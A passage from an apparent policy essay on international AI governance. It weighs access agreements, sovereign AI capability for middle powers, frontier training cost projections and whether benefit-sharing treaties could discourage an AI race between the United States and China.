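A formal agreement would still change the incentives. A Chinese company that uses false accounts to get around today's limits has little to lose if the model's owner closes them. If access were legal and valuable, the Chinese government would have a reason to police its companies, because the whole country could lose access if one of them copied the model. It might not do so if it valued the copied abilities more than the access.

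### Services or capability?

Many governments want to be able to build AI themselves. Abecassis and colleagues argue that relying on foreign models lets their owners spy on a country, cut off its access or raise prices, while avoiding those models leaves the country behind economically and militarily. Britain turned down American atomic bombs in 1949 for a similar reason. The argument is strongest for defence and public services, because citizens can't switch to another tax office if theirs depends on an unreliable supplier.

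Dennis and colleagues argue that most people will not need to build an AI system from scratch to benefit from one. They also think markets may spread the benefits without any special scheme, since prices have fallen quickly and anyone can download good models. Access to AI services is therefore a reasonable offer to poor countries but a weaker bargaining tool, because a country that can already buy or download a good model won't give up much for the promise of another.

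Middle powers could instead build frontier models together, but catching up would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. They count about 1.08 million top-end chips or the equivalent in the United States in October 2025, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. They hope middle powers can make up some of the gap in computing power by choosing research directions that need less of it.

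They are more optimistic about people. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in American companies, so it is weak evidence of how many would return.

The case for a joint project also depends on how good freely available models remain. Abecassis and colleagues put them more than six months behind the best closed models and expected governments to restrict their release eventually. Epoch AI later estimated a shorter gap. Governments can save a lot of money by using open models while the gap stays small, but companies might stop publishing them.

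### Can benefits replace being first?

Stafford and Trager found that paying a laggard to stay out of a race can fail, because the laggard loses bargaining power as the leader pulls away. Shares in a joint project might be more reliable than yearly payments, since the laggard would own them from the start. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state might give up a risky race if it could count on a share of the winner's benefits. But that share has value only if the winner honours it, and after winning it might be strong enough to ignore any court or ally. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce a treaty against the winner.

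Money also cannot protect the loser from attack. Forethought's promise to respect other countries' sovereignty addresses that fear, but it has the same enforcement problem. Joint control over the weights and data centres would be more convincing, because it would limit what the winner could do even if it broke its promises. However, the treaty reserves that control for its founders. China could join only as a later investor, with votes but no part of the key and no switch.

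Dennis and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. They recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for internet connections and for AI applications in health or farming. These could help poor countries a great deal, but they would give the United States and China no reason to stop racing each other.
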